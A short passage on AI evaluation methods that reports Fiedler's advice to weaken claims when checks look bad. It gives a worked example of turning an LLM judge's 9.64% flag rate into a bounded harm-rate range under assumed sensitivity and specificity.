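Fiedler adds that when the checks look bad, evaluators should weaken their claims rather than pick the estimator with the most favourable result. For the example with no new labels, evaluators could write: "The judge flagged 9.64% of model B's replies. People have labelled only model A's replies, so the ranges we assume here for the judge's sensitivity and specificity are untested on model B. If sensitivity on model B is between 0.80 and 0.95 and specificity is between 0.92 and 0.95, the harm rate is between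 1.9% and 6.2%, not counting sampling error."
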